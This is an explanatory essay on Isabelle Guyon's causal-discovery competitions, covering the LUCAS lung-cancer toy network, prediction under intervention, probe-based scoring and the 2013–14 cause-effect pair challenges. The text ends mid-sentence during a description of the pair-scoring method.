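# Isabelle Guyon's causality challenges and the benchmarking of causal discovery

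## Why accurate prediction is not causal understanding

Causal discovery is the task of inferring from data which variables cause which. For example, a doctor who notices that a habit and a disease occur together wants to know whether ending the habit would prevent the disease. Experiments give the most trustworthy answers, but many are expensive and some would be unethical. Researchers have therefore proposed algorithms that look for causes in data collected without experiments. Isabelle Guyon, a machine-learning researcher, led two public competitions, in 2008 and in 2013–14, to test how well such algorithms work.

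Guyon was born in Paris in 1961 and completed a doctorate on neural networks there in 1988. She, Bernhard Boser and Vladimir Vapnik invented the support-vector machine at Bell Laboratories in 1992, and it became a standard classification method. She has organised machine-learning competitions since 2003, founded the non-profit ChaLearn in 2011 to run them, and has worked at Google DeepMind since October 2022.

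The causality competitions grew out of the Causality Workbench, a project that Guyon and several colleagues began in 2007 to test causal discovery methods systematically. Guyon, Satnikov and Aliferis (2011) described it in *Time Series Analysis with the Causality Workbench* as a web portal with datasets, models, software and a "virtual laboratory", where researchers run simulated experiments on artificial systems. In *Causality workbench*, the abstract of a talk at Carnegie Mellon University, Guyon argued that competitions identify the techniques that work and draw new researchers into a field, and she asked what makes a competition conclusive. This is hard to answer for causal discovery, because the usual way of scoring a learning algorithm does not measure whether a causal method does what it is meant to do.

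### Scoring a classifier

A classifier is a program that predicts a category, called the target, from other variables, called features. Suppose the target is whether a patient has lung cancer and the features are entries in the patient's medical record. Researchers randomly split the records into a training set, from which the program learns, and a test set, where the target is hidden and the program must predict it. This split exposes a program that has merely memorised its training data.

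A common score is the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. It equals the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive case (here a patient with cancer) above a random negative one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Because the split is random, the training and test sets come from the same distribution. If nobody interfered with the patients, that is the natural distribution, and a high AUC is good evidence that the classifier will do well on other patients left alone. An intervention, or manipulation, is different because an outside agent sets a variable's value, so the variable's usual causes no longer affect it. A chapter by Guyon, Olivier Goudet and Diviyan Kalainathan in *Cause Effect Pairs in Machine Learning* (Guyon, Statnikov and Batu, 2019), a volume of tutorials and competition papers, illustrates the idea with a thermometer.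 Heating the room moves the needle, but moving the needle by hand does not heat the room, even though each predicts the other very well for someone who only observes them.

### An invented lung-cancer network

The organisers made up a small example called LUCAS, for "lung cancer simple set", to explain the 2008 competition to entrants. It was not part of the competition, and its numbers have no medical meaning. The organisers published all the numbers in *LUCAS and LUCAP are lung cancer toy datasets*, so anyone can calculate exactly what an intervention would do.

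LUCAS has a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly causes. Anxiety and peer pressure cause smoking. Smoking causes yellow fingers and lung cancer. A genetic factor causes lung cancer and attention disorder. Cancer and allergy cause coughing, cancer and coughing cause fatigue, and fatigue and attention disorder cause car accidents. The last variable, being born on an even day, has no arrows. Every variable is either present or absent, and a table gives the probability that it is present for each combination of its direct causes.

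The calculation starts with cancer. The genetic factor is present in 0.1595 of the population, so the probability of cancer is:

- for smokers, 0.8405 × 0.8393 + 0.1595 × 0.9935 = 0.864
- for non-smokers, 0.8405 × 0.2315 + 0.1595 × 0.8700 = 0.333

The probability of smoking, averaged over anxiety and peer pressure, is 0.759. The overall probability of cancer is therefore 0.759 × 0.864 + 0.241 × 0.333 = 0.736.

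Coughing depends on cancer and on allergy, which 0.3284 of the population have. The probability of coughing is:

- with cancer, 0.6716 × 0.7664 + 0.3284 × 0.9995 = 0.843
- without cancer, 0.6716 × 0.1347 + 0.3284 × 0.6459 = 0.303

By Bayes' rule, the probability of cancer among people who cough is (0.736 × 0.843) / (0.736 × 0.843 + 0.264 × 0.303) = 0.886. Among people who do not cough, it is (0.736 × 0.157) / (0.736 × 0.157 + 0.264 × 0.697) = 0.386. A cough is therefore useful evidence when diagnosing cancer.

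Now suppose an outside agent decides who coughs, say by giving some people a perfect cough medicine and others an irritant. The arrows from cancer and allergy into coughing disappear. Cancer still arises from smoking and genetics, so its probability is 0.736 both among those made to cough and among those kept from coughing. If the agent sets smoking instead, the arrows from anxiety and peer pressure into smoking disappear, but the arrow from smoking to cancer stays. The probability of cancer is then 0.864 among those made to smoke and 0.333 among those kept from smoking. These probabilities match the observed ones because nothing that causes smoking in LUCAS affects cancer by any other route.

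Painting or scrubbing everyone's fingers, like intervening on coughing, would not change the probability of cancer, but for a different reason. Yellow fingers neither cause cancer nor result from it, but smoking causes both. Dependence between two variables due to a common cause is called confounding, and here it is strong. The probability of cancer is 0.83 among people with yellow fingers and 0.42 among the rest. The genetic factor also confounds attention disorder and cancer, though more weakly.

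| Variable | Relation to cancer | Probability of cancer when observed absent / present | Probability of cancer when set absent / present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Direct cause | 0.33 / 0.86 | 0.33 / 0.86 |
| Coughing | Direct effect | 0.39 / 0.89 | 0.74 / 0.74 |
| Yellow fingers | Common cause (smoking) | 0.42 / 0.83 | 0.74 / 0.74 |
| Attention disorder | Common cause (genetics) | 0.71 / 0.78 | 0.74 / 0.74 |

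The same tables yield the AUC of each variable as a classifier's only feature. On a test set from the natural distribution, the AUC is 0.77 for coughing and 0.75 for smoking, so the symptom ranks slightly above the cause. If the agent sets each variable by tossing a coin, coughing drops to 0.5, no better than guessing, and smoking rises to 0.78. A health ministry that chose its policy by the natural ranking would treat coughing, which would leave the cancer rate at 74 per cent of the population. Eliminating smoking would lower it to 33 per cent.

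### The shrinking Markov blanket

A classifier does not need every available feature. The Markov blanket of a target consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Once these are known, no other variable helps predict the target. In LUCAS, the Markov blanket of cancer consists of smoking, genetics, coughing, fatigue and allergy.

Allergy by itself has no connection with cancer, but it helps predict cancer among people who cough because it is another possible explanation for the cough. In that group, the probability of cancer is 0.94 for those without an allergy and 0.81 for those with one.

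The organisers built three versions of the example, all with the same natural training data and each with a different test set:

- In LUCAS0 nobody intervenes, and all five members of the blanket are useful.
- In LUCAS1 an agent sets smoking, yellow fingers, fatigue and attention disorder. Fatigue no longer responds to cancer and leaves the blanket, so four variables remain. Coughing is still among them, because the agent left it alone.
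- In LUCAS2 the agent sets everything except cancer. Only the direct causes, smoking and genetics, still predict it.

The organisers conceded that real experimenters can seldom manipulate every variable. They also warned that the Markov blanket is the ideal set of features only for someone who has learned the graph and its probabilities perfectly. With a limited training set, a classifier may predict better if it also uses more distant relatives of the target, such as yellow fingers when the target is cancer. These variables are redundant in theory, but in practice they help to average out errors. Choosing the right variables and predicting well are therefore related aims, but success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

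### The argument and its objections

*Design and Analysis of the Causation and Prediction Challenge* (Guyon, Aliferis and colleagues, 2008) makes the case with the same two variables. Prohibiting smoking may prevent lung cancer, but a cough medicine would not. The paper states that under interventions "variable predictive power and causality are tied together". The argument runs as follows.

1. A variable can help predict a target without causing it.
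2. An intervention changes which variables predict the target.
3. A test set from the natural distribution cannot reveal whether a method will cope with that change.
4. So a test of causal methods needs test data drawn under intervention.

A variable can predict another without causing it. If coughing predicts cancer, then (chance and biased sampling aside) one causes the other or something else causes both. A good predictor is therefore at least a clue to where the causes lie, but it does not show the direction of causation, which determines what an intervention will do. Guyon, Goudet and Kalainathan stressed in the 2019 volume that an equation which predicts Y from X does not imply that X causes Y, even if it reproduces their joint distribution faithfully. Under some assumptions, such an equation exists in both directions.

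A predictive formula can give more weight to an effect than to a cause. *Causality* (Wassermann, 2025), a lecture that credits a presentation by Guyon and others as its basis, gives an example in which X causes Y and Y causes Z. The equations are Y = 0.5X + noise and Z = Y + noise, with noise of equal size in each. The best prediction of Y from X and Z is 0.25X + 0.5Z, which gives the effect, Z, twice the weight of the cause, X. A reader who took this formula for a causal model would try to control Y by changing Z, which would not affect Y.

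An intervention can change which variables predict the target, but not every intervention does, and the causal graph determines which variables remain predictive. In LUCAS1, smoking still predicts cancer after an agent sets it, and coughing also remains informative. Discarding every variable the agent manipulated would rightly remove yellow fingers, fatigue and attention disorder, but it would also remove smoking, a direct cause that still carries a great deal of information. Distinguishing smoking from the other three requires knowing the direction of the arrows in the graph.

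Later work on modern classifiers supports the distinction between accurate prediction and causal understanding. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) used a dataset in which one binary variable, A, causes another, B, and both affect the model's input. Intervening on B makes the two independent. The more statistically dependent the model's internal representations of A and B remained under intervention, the more accuracy the model tended to lose. This is a correlation on synthetic data, but it is what one would expect if the model had learned to use A as a shortcut for predicting B.

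A stronger objection is that a natural test set should be able to test causal discovery algorithms, because natural data contain causal information and many of these algorithms rely on it. In LUCAS, for example, allergy and cancer are independent overall but dependent among people who cough. If coughing caused both, or lay on a causal path from one to the other, they would be dependent overall too. An algorithm with enough data can therefore infer, without any experiment, that both arrows point into coughing.

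Entrants in the 2008 competition had only natural data to train on, which presupposes that causes can be learned from such data. But predictive accuracy on a natural test set does not measure whether an entrant has learned them. An entrant who has every causal arrow right can earn the same AUC as one who has merely noted that coughing goes with cancer. Independence patterns in the data are also incomplete evidence, because they cannot distinguish "X causes Y" from "Y causes X" when only those two variables are available, as Guyon, Goudet and Kalainathan pointed out. In larger networks, they often leave some arrows undirected.

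The conclusion is more open to dispute than the premises. People turn to causal discovery because experiments are costly, risky or forbidden, so a benchmark that requires experimental data seems to need what is unavailable. A partial reply is that a benchmark needs such data only once, in a few settings where experiments are possible, and the methods that pass can then be used where they are not. This leaves open how far success in one setting carries over to another, which tests on an artificial network cannot settle. Guyon has never presented causal discovery as a replacement for experiments. In the preface to the 2019 volume, Guyon and colleagues wrote that causal hypotheses drawn from observation still need experimental evaluation, and that they are valuable because they can guide large experimental programmes and reduce their cost.

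Organisers can also test a causal method by comparing its answers with causal relations they already know, as Guyon did in her competitions of 2013–14. Her premises therefore establish only that a causal benchmark needs evidence from beyond the natural test set, and data drawn under intervention are one source of it. The particular advantage of interventional data is that they test what a doctor or a ministry wants from a causal method, and that a program can compete without producing a graph.

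In *Causality challenge*, Guyon (2008) invited entries to the first competition. She expected that good predictions under manipulation would require knowledge of causal relationships, since acting on a target's causes may change it while acting on its consequences should not. But she also encouraged people with other approaches to enter, and left it to the contestants to show whether causal methods would predict better than ordinary ones after an intervention.

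## The 2008 challenge: predicting under intervention

Guyon announced the Causation and Prediction Challenge in January 2008, with a deadline of 30 April. The four tasks shared one design, which Guyon and colleagues described in the proceedings of a workshop held in Hong Kong that June. In each task, contestants had to predict a binary target from other variables. They received one training set from the natural distribution and three test sets, numbered 0, 1 and 2, with the target's values withheld. Test set 0 also came from the natural distribution, while test sets 1 and 2 came from a system in which an outside agent manipulated some of the variables. The natural test set of the task called REGED, for example, is REGED0.

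### The four tasks

| Task | Target | Origin of the data | Features | Training cases | Cases per test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REGED | Subtype of lung cancer | Simulated gene activity | 999 | 500 | 20,000 |
| SIDO | Whether a molecule is active against HIV | Real, with artificial variables added | 4,932 | 12,678 | 10,000 |
| CINA | Whether a person has a high income | Real census records, with artificial variables added | 132 | 16,033 | 10,000 |
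| MARTI | Subtype of lung cancer | REGED with measurement noise added | 1,024 | 500 | 20,000 |

The organisers generated REGED with a simulator trained on real measurements of gene activity. They could therefore manipulate any variable, and they changed 100 in each manipulated test set. *Causal feature selection for predicting interventions*, a master's thesis by Van Buggenhout (2016), describes these manipulations. In REGED1 the organisers manipulated one direct cause of the target, five of its most predictive direct effects and 94 variables outside its immediate neighbourhood. In REGED2 they manipulated one direct cause, all 13 direct effects and 86 other variables. They altered the network before generating the data, so a change in a cause spread to its effects. If they had overwritten the values afterwards, a manipulated cause would have lost its connection with the target.

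MARTI added a measurement problem. Chang and Lin (2008), in *Feature Ranking Using Linear SVM*, explained that the organisers added 25 "calibrant" variables, whose values were zero plus a little noise, and then added noise to the training set that was similar for neighbouring positions in a 32 × 32 array. The test sets did not have this added noise, so even MARTI0 differed from the training data, and contestants had to clean that data as well as look for causes.

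Contestants received the list of manipulated variables for REGED1 and some information about the manipulations in MARTI. For SIDO and CINA, they knew that the organisers had manipulated the artificial variables, but not which variables were artificial.

### Two scores

The Tscore is the AUC of a contestant's predictions of the target on a test set. The organisers ranked contestants on each task by the average of their three Tscores, so the natural test set counted for a third of the result.

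The Fscore measures how well a contestant chose the right variables, which on simulated data are the target's Markov blanket in the test distribution. For a ranked list of variables, the Fscore is the chance that a random member of the blanket ranks above a random non-member. For an unranked list, it is the average of the share of the blanket that the contestant included and the share of other variables left out.

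The Fscore did not affect the ranking. In *LUCAS and LUCAP are lung cancer toy datasets*, the organisers explained that the goal was to predict the target, not to discover the Markov blanket, and that the Fscore would not necessarily correlate with the prediction score. Leaving the Fscore out of the ranking also let contestants with no causal method compete on equal terms.

### Probes

The organisers had only records of molecules and people for SIDO and CINA, so nobody could manipulate the real variables. Nobody knew the true causal graph either. The organisers therefore added probes, artificial variables that they knew did not cause the target. They illustrated the method with LUCAP, a version of the invented lung-cancer network LUCAS that has 143 features instead of 11.

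1. Treat the original variables as real data with an unknown causal graph.
2. Compute each probe from some of the real variables and add noise. The arrows run from real variables to probes, so no probe causes cancer, though many predict it.
3. Shuffle the columns, so that contestants cannot tell probes from real variables by their position.
4. Leave the probes alone in the training set and in LUCAP0.
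5. In LUCAP1 and LUCAP2, set every probe to values chosen from outside. This cuts the probes off from the real variables, and they no longer predict cancer.

A contestant who relied on probes will now predict badly. The Fscore for these test sets is the chance that the contestant ranked a randomly chosen real variable above a randomly chosen probe.

The probes are meant to stand in for real variables that do not cause the target. If a contestant selects 10 per cent of the probes, the organisers can infer that the contestant also selected about 10 per cent of the real non-causes. They said this requires enough probes, and probes that model the distribution of the non-causes well. The Fscore is then linearly related to the score they would have liked to compute, the probability R that a random cause ranks above a random non-cause.

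A short calculation shows why. Let c be the share of causes among the real variables. A random real variable is a cause with probability c, and then it ranks above a random probe with probability R. Otherwise it is a non-cause, which ranks above a similar probe half the time. So

Fscore = c × R + (1 − c) × ½.

If a fifth of the real variables are causes, a random ranking gets an Fscore of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets only 0.6. A low Fscore can therefore be a good result, and converting it into R requires knowing c.

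The inference fails if probes do not resemble real non-causes. If the formula that generates the probes leaves a recognisable pattern, a contestant could rank every probe last and get an Fscore of 1 without being able to distinguish real causes from real effects. If probes instead look more like causes than the real non-causes do, the Fscore will understate the contestant's ability. A partial check is possible because, under the organisers' conditions, the Fscore cannot exceed (1 + c)/2, apart from chance variation, where c is the fraction of real variables that are causes. Chang and Lin's Fscore on both manipulated CINA test sets was 0.705. If the conditions held, at least 41 per cent of the real census variables would have to be causes of high income. That is possible, but the probes may have been easier to reject than real non-causes.

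Even perfect probes cannot reveal whether a contestant has mistaken a real effect of the target for a cause. Coughing is a real variable in LUCAP, so nobody manipulates it, and it predicts cancer as well in LUCAP1 as in LUCAP0. A contestant who mistakes it for a cause loses nothing on the Tscore, and the Fscore also counts it as a correct choice. SIDO and CINA therefore penalised contestants for relying on artificial effects of the target but not real ones. Only REGED and MARTI, which were simulated, could penalise contestants for relying on real effects.

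### Scores under manipulation

The table gives the Tscores on test sets 0, 1 and 2, in that order. The best scores on the three test sets may come from different contestants. The organisers estimated the highest attainable score using causal knowledge that contestants did not have.

| Task | Best contestant | Estimated maximum | Chang and Lin | Chang and Lin's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REGED | 1.000 / 0.998 / 0.860 | 1.000 / 0.998 / 0.954 | 1.000 / 0.956 / 0.839 | 1 |
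| SIDO | 0.944 / 0.753 / 0.668 | 0.947 / 0.789 / 0.767 | 0.943 / 0.752 / 0.624 | 2 |
| CINA | 0.979 / 0.898 / 0.816 | 0.979 / 0.898 / 0.891 | 0.972 / 0.845 / 0.816 | 1 |
| MARTI | 1.000 / 0.947 / 0.798 | 1.000 / 0.954 / 0.827 | 0.991 / 0.921 / 0.761 | 3 |

Averaged over the four tasks, the best score fell from 0.98 on the natural test sets to 0.90 on the first manipulated sets and 0.79 on the second. Much of this fall was unavoidable, because an intervention that disconnects the target's effects also removes information about the target. The estimated maximum achievable score also fell, from 0.98 to 0.91 and then 0.86. Roughly three-fifths of the decline was therefore due to the harder problem, and the rest to what contestants failed to learn. The true limit may be higher on five of the twelve test sets, where the estimate equals the best contestant's score to four decimal places.

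Chang and Lin won two of the four tasks without any causal method. They trained a linear support-vector machine, which predicts from a weighted sum of the features, and ranked the features by the size of their weights, a technique that Guyon and others had published in 2002. They used the same model for all three test sets of a task and ignored what the organisers had revealed about the manipulated variables. They warned that their success did not show that the top-ranked features were causes, because the method ranks by relevance and places both direct causes and direct effects near the top.

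The Fscore was an unreliable guide to predictive success. In the proceedings that Guyon and colleagues edited, Mehreen Saeed reported the best feature scores of any contestant on SIDO1 and SIDO2, but ranked fourth on SIDO for prediction. Chang and Lin, who came second, had an Fscore of 0.57 on both test sets, not far above the 0.5 of a random ranking. Their results on CINA suggest one reason for the mismatch, which is that the Fscore covers the whole ranking, while a good prediction may depend on a few variables at the top. Their Fscore was the same on CINA1 and CINA2, although their best predictions used 64 variables on the first and only four on the second. These results come from only two contestants, so they cannot establish how closely the scores agreed across the field.

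### How contestants could succeed without causal knowledge

The rules helped contestants decide how many variables to use, which should have required causal knowledge. Contestants could rank their variables and submit separate predictions based on the first one, two, four, eight and so on. The organisers then counted the one with the highest AUC on the test set. Chang and Lin acknowledged that this indirectly used information from the test data.

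The effect may have been large on CINA2. Their model scored 0.816 with four variables, the best result of any contestant, while a linear support-vector machine using all 132 scored 0.610. Cross-validation, which estimates performance by repeatedly setting aside part of the training data, favoured 64 variables. A contestant working only from natural data would have had no obvious reason to stop at four. Someone who knew the causal graph might have had a reason, but the rules did not require one.

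Before the deadline, contestants could also see online which quartile each submission fell into. Chang and Lin, who submitted 60 entries, used this feedback to choose their method. For example, they filtered the noise in MARTI after finding that they could not reach the top quartile otherwise.

The test sets also contained the values of all the features, with only the target hidden. In *When causality matters for prediction*, slides for a workshop later that year, Tillman and Spirtes (2008) contrasted this with the usual problem of predicting the effects of an intervention that nobody has yet carried out. In the challenge, the agent had already acted and the system had settled before contestants made their predictions. A ministry choosing between policies has no data from after the intervention, but contestants could look for signs of manipulation by comparing the test features with the training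 features. Van Buggenhout later built an algorithm on this idea: if two variables give the same predictions on natural data but very different ones on manipulated data, the agent has probably manipulated one of them.

Despite these weaknesses, the manipulated test sets revealed differences that the natural ones did not. Chang and Lin tried four ways of ranking features on LUCAP. All four gave an AUC of 0.97 on the natural test set, but on the manipulated set, LUCAP2, their AUCs were 0.92, 0.87, 0.75 and 0.60. The best ranking used the weights of a support-vector machine, which is not a causal method. The manipulated test set therefore distinguished robust predictors from fragile ones, but not causal methods from others.

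### Causal methods in the competition

Brown and Tsamardinos (2008), in *A Strategy for Making Predictions Under Manipulation*, took the route that the organisers had expected contestants to need. They inferred a causal graph and used it to work out which variables would remain predictive. Their procedure had five steps:

1. Find the target's Markov blanket, even where variables are informative only in combination. For example, a target may depend on whether an odd or even number of variables are present, in which case each variable alone may be useless.
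2. Reduce the problem to a size that the later algorithms can handle.
3. Find the connections between the remaining variables and orient the arrows.
4. Separate causal connections from those due to confounding.
5. Select the blanket that remains after the manipulation.

Each step depends on the ones before it. If the procedure reverses an arrow in step 3, it may treat an effect as a cause in step 5 and keep a variable that the intervention has made useless. In the same proceedings, Jianxin Yin and colleagues tried to limit such errors by orienting only the arrows near the target. This required less computation and made the statistical tests more powerful.

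*Causal & Non-Causal Feature Selection for Ridge Regression* (Cawley, 2008) compared the two approaches using the same classifier throughout: ridge regression, a linear method that discourages large weights. Cawley trained it on the inferred Markov blanket, the inferred direct causes, the inferred direct effects, features chosen by a non-causal method, and all the features. Across all the challenge datasets, causal selection did not significantly improve predictive accuracy, a result he called "somewhat surprising".

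### What Cawley's result counts against

Guyon argued that knowing the true causal graph helps to predict under intervention. Cawley tested graphs that algorithms had inferred from limited data, so his result would count against her argument only if the true graph did not help either. Van Buggenhout's reference calculations for REGED show that the true graph can help a great deal. He trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on sets of variables taken from the true graph. He measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on positive and negative cases, which is 0.5 for guessing.

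| Variables used | REGED0 | REGED1 | REGED2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 999 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Markov blanket | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Markov blanket without the variables manipulated in REGED1 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Direct causes only | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The feature set that predicted best on natural data was almost useless on REGED2, where the direct causes predicted as well as before. The direct causes were not the best choice on REGED1 because, as in LUCAS1, the agent had not manipulated some of the target's effects, so those effects still helped predict it.

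These figures probably exaggerate the advantage as the challenge measured it. Chang and Lin's linear model, using all 999 variables, had an AUC of 0.94 on REGED1 and 0.74 on REGED2. The two sets of results come from different classifiers and use different measures. An intervention can push most cases to the same side of a classifier's decision threshold while leaving their order largely intact. Balanced accuracy then falls sharply, but the AUC changes little.

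Cawley's result is more damaging to the algorithms of the time. In *When causality matters for prediction* (2010), Tillman and Spirtes, one of the challenge's organisers, investigated why methods that ignored causality could do better. They found that causal methods avoid one kind of error but are particularly prone to others, such as overfitting the training data and assuming the wrong mathematical form for the relationships between variables. With 500 training cases and 999 variables, as in REGED, those errors can outweigh the benefit.

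They also identified conditions under which a manipulation should not affect predictions. In LUCAS, for example, a classifier that has learned the probability of cancer given its exact Markov blanket needs no correction if an agent sets smoking, allergy or yellow fingers. It goes wrong only if the agent sets coughing or fatigue, the direct effects of cancer. By the same reasoning, only five of the 100 manipulations in REGED1 would mislead a perfect classifier of this kind, against 13 in REGED2. A test that manipulates few of the target's effects therefore gives little opportunity to demonstrate the value of causal methods.

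The difficulty has persisted beyond the algorithms of 2008. In 2026, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* reported that variables selected by causal discovery rarely gave better predictions than the full set of features. (The Markov boundary is the smallest Markov blanket.) It offered two explanations. First, discovery algorithms are designed to recover the graph rather than to predict well, and wrongly omitting a variable affects prediction very differently from wrongly including one. Second, many sets of variables besides the exact boundary beat the full set. The paper studied prediction from tabular data in general, so its results bear more on the algorithms than on Guyon's claim about interventions.

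### How many interventions a test needs

The challenge also raises a converse question: would a contestant who predicted well under intervention have to possess a causal model? Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that the answer is yes, given enough interventions. Their theorem concerns an agent that observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a reward. It assumes that:

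- the decision does not affect the variables on which the reward depends;
- no single way of deciding is best under every change to the environment;
- the agent knows what has changed and decides optimally under a very wide range of interventions, including mixtures of them.

For almost all causal networks, the agent's decisions in all of these cases are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and its probabilities for the variables that affect the reward. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate.

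A classifier fits the first assumption, because predicting that a patient has cancer does not affect whether the patient has it. The second holds whenever an intervention changes the best prediction, as it does when an agent sets the value of coughing. The challenge did not come close to meeting the third, because it had only two manipulated test sets per task and contestants did not always know what the agent had changed. Chang and Lin did not adapt to the interventions at all, and they scored between 0.07 and 0.14 below the estimated maximum on the second manipulated test sets, so their success is consistent with the theorem.

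Two interventions leave most of a causal graph untested. In LUCAS2, where only smoking and genetics still predict cancer, a contestant who believed that yellow fingers cause smoking could make the same predictions as one who knew that smoking causes yellow fingers. Even a perfect score would show only that the contestant knew how cancer depends on its direct causes. To test the rest of the graph by prediction, the organisers would have needed many more interventions and targets other than cancer.

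## Causal direction as a classification problem

Guyon's competitions of 2013–14 tested whether a program could find the causal direction between two variables from their paired values alone, without names, dates or other variables. The values might be the altitudes and mean temperatures of weather stations, where altitude affects temperature and not the reverse. The organisers used pairs for which they already knew the answer.

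### From eight pairs to a competition

The usual causal discovery algorithms look for conditional independence, meaning that two variables carry no information about each other once a third is held fixed. With only two variables there is no third to hold fixed, so these algorithms cannot determine the causal direction. Dominik Janzing, who wrote the opening chapter of the 2019 volume edited by Guyon and colleagues, recalled being told in private conversations and anonymous referee reports that the problem could not be solved.

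Janzing helped make inferring causal direction a public task. Later in 2008 the Causality Workbench ran a second competition, the "pot-luck" challenge, in which participants could propose their own tasks. Mooij and Janzing contributed eight datasets, which they described in *Distinguishing between cause and effect* (2010). Each was a sample of two statistically dependent variables, one of which was known to cause the other, and entrants had to say which was the cause. Eight pairs are too few to separate skill from luck, since someone guessing at random gets at least six right about one time in seven.

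Guyon set out to enlarge the collection, and her team at first planned to publish only test pairs. Guyon, Goudet and Kalainathan recount in *Evaluation Methods of Cause-Effect Pairs* (2019) that discussions with Ben Hamner of Kaggle, a company that hosts data-science competitions, persuaded the team to also publish training pairs with the answers. Entrants could then learn what causal pairs look like instead of starting from a theory. The first round opened on Kaggle in March 2013 and lasted five months. The second ran on the Codalab platform from April to June 2014, and entrants had to submit code that produced answers quickly.

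### How direction can leave a trace

A small example from the chapter shows why the task is not hopeless. Let X be uniform between −1 and 1, and let X cause Y through Y = X + Z, where Z is noise that is independent of X and uniform between −0.5 and 0.5.

| Value held fixed | Range of the other variable | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | Y from −0.5 to 0.5 | 1 |
| X = 0.9 | Y from 0.4 to 1.4 | 1 |
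| Y = 0 | X from −0.5 to 0.5 | 1 |
| Y = 1 | X from 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Y = 1.4 | X from 0.9 to 1 | 0.1 |

The spread of Y is the same at every value of X, but the spread of X narrows at extreme values of Y, because a very large Y arises only when X and Z are both large. Anyone with enough data points could notice this asymmetry without knowing what the variables are.

The trace disappears if X and Z are both Gaussian. If X has a standard deviation of 1 and Z one of 0.5, then Y = X + Z can also be written as X = 0.8Y + noise, where the noise has a variance of 0.2 and is independent of Y. Once X and Y are rescaled to the same variance, swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so no method can recover the causal direction from it.

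A functional causal model is an equation Y := f(X, noise), read as the process that generates Y from X. Without restrictions on f, such a model fits in both directions for any pair of continuous variables. In one such model, the noise is the rank of Y among all cases with the same X, scaled from 0 to 1. This rank is uniformly distributed for every value of X, so it is independent of X, and the two together determine Y. The same construction works with X and Y exchanged. A method can therefore infer direction only by assuming something about the form of the equation.

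The additive-noise method, which Patrik Hoyer and colleagues proposed in 2009, assumes that the noise is simply added: Y = f(X) + noise, where f may be curved and the noise is independent of X. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, set out the procedure:

1. Fit a curve that predicts Y from X, and compute the residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted values.
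2. Measure how strongly the residuals depend on X.
3. Fit a curve that predicts X from Y, and measure how strongly its residuals depend on Y.
4. Choose the direction in which the dependence is weaker.

Comparing the two directions avoids a problem with testing each one separately. Even in the correct direction, errors in the fitted curve make the residuals depend slightly on the input, and nobody knew how much dependence a test should allow. Mooij and colleagues proved that one version of the procedure finds the right direction given enough data, if an additive-noise model holds in exactly one direction and certain technical conditions are met. In *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models*, Peters, Mooij and colleagues (2013) extended the idea to larger networks, showing that under mild conditions additive noise determines the whole causal graph, including the edges that independence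 tests leave undirected.

These results assume that the true process has additive noise. If the model fits in only one direction, inferring that this direction is the causal one is a further step. Janzing and Steudel (2009), in *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory*, argued that the opposite hypothesis would require an unlikely coincidence. In the uniform example, if Y caused X, the distribution of Y and the mechanism that produces X from Y would be set separately. Yet the probability density of Y at each point is exactly half the width of the range of X values possible there, and both begin to fall at Y = 0.5. If X causes Y, this match follows from adding noise to X.

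The argument makes the wrong answer unlikely but not impossible. Janzing constructed a case in which the simpler equation runs from effect to cause. A ball flies towards a point where a wall appears at random. The ball's starting position causes its later position, but the same start can lead to two later positions, depending on whether the ball bounces. Each later position corresponds to only one start. An additive-noise method would choose the wrong direction because the backward fit leaves no residuals.

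### Scatter plots as training examples

The competitions did not commit entrants to additive noise or to any other assumption. Each pair had one of four labels:

- X causes Y;
- Y causes X;
- X and Y are dependent, but neither causes the other;
- X and Y are independent.

Each example is a whole scatter plot, and the program must predict its label. Guyon and colleagues compared this with recognising handwritten digits. A scatter plot corresponds to the image of a digit, the number of points to the number of pixels, and the causal label to the name of the digit. A person writes a digit as a sequence of strokes, but a program can usually recognise it from the finished image. Similarly, a cause precedes its effect, but the entrants' programs were not given the order of events. A digit recogniser also needs only enough labelled examples, not a theory of how hands move.

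Treating causal direction as a classification problem requires specifying where the examples come from. David Lopez-Paz and colleagues later described this source as a mother distribution, from which nature or an organiser draws a joint distribution of two variables, X and Y, with its causal label. Points drawn from that joint distribution then form a scatter plot. In genetics, for example, the mother distribution might cover all pairs of genes in an organism. Experiments would establish the labels of some pairs, and a classifier trained on those would predict the rest.

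The analogy with image classification is weakest for the labels, because nobody can check a causal label by looking at a scatter plot the way they can check that an image shows a seven. Frederick Eberhardt made a similar point about pictures of cats and dogs in the closing tutorial chapter of the 2019 volume. People know roughly what range of pictures a classifier will be given, but they have little idea what range of causal relations the world contains. A training set of causal pairs is therefore partly a guess about that range.

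### The causation coefficient and the score

Entrants had to give each pair a single number, which the organisers called a causation coefficient by analogy with a correlation coefficient. A large positive value means that X seems to cause Y, a large negative value that Y seems to cause X, and a value near zero that neither seems true or the program cannot tell. Guyon and colleagues required three properties of a coefficient C:

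1. Exchanging the variables reverses the sign: C(X, Y) = −C(Y, X).
2. Some threshold θ, not below zero, gives the decision: conclude that X causes Y if C(X, Y) > θ, and otherwise do not.
3. Units do not matter: C(aX + b, cY + d) = C(X, Y) for any constants with a and c not zero.

To get such a coefficient from the additive-noise method, one standardises the variables, then subtracts the dependence left by the forward fit from the dependence left by the backward fit. The properties also confirm that the Gaussian example cannot be solved. By the third property, rescaling does not change C. X and Y are interchangeable after rescaling, so C(X, Y) = C(Y, X). But by the first property, C(X, Y) = −C(Y, X), so C must be zero.

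The score was the average of two AUCs. One measured how well the coefficient ranked pairs in which X causes Y above all the others, and the other how well it ranked pairs in which Y causes X below all the others. The score thus combined two skills, finding the direction and recognising pairs with no causal relation, but it did not treat them equally. Suppose the four labels are equally common, as they roughly were in the competition:

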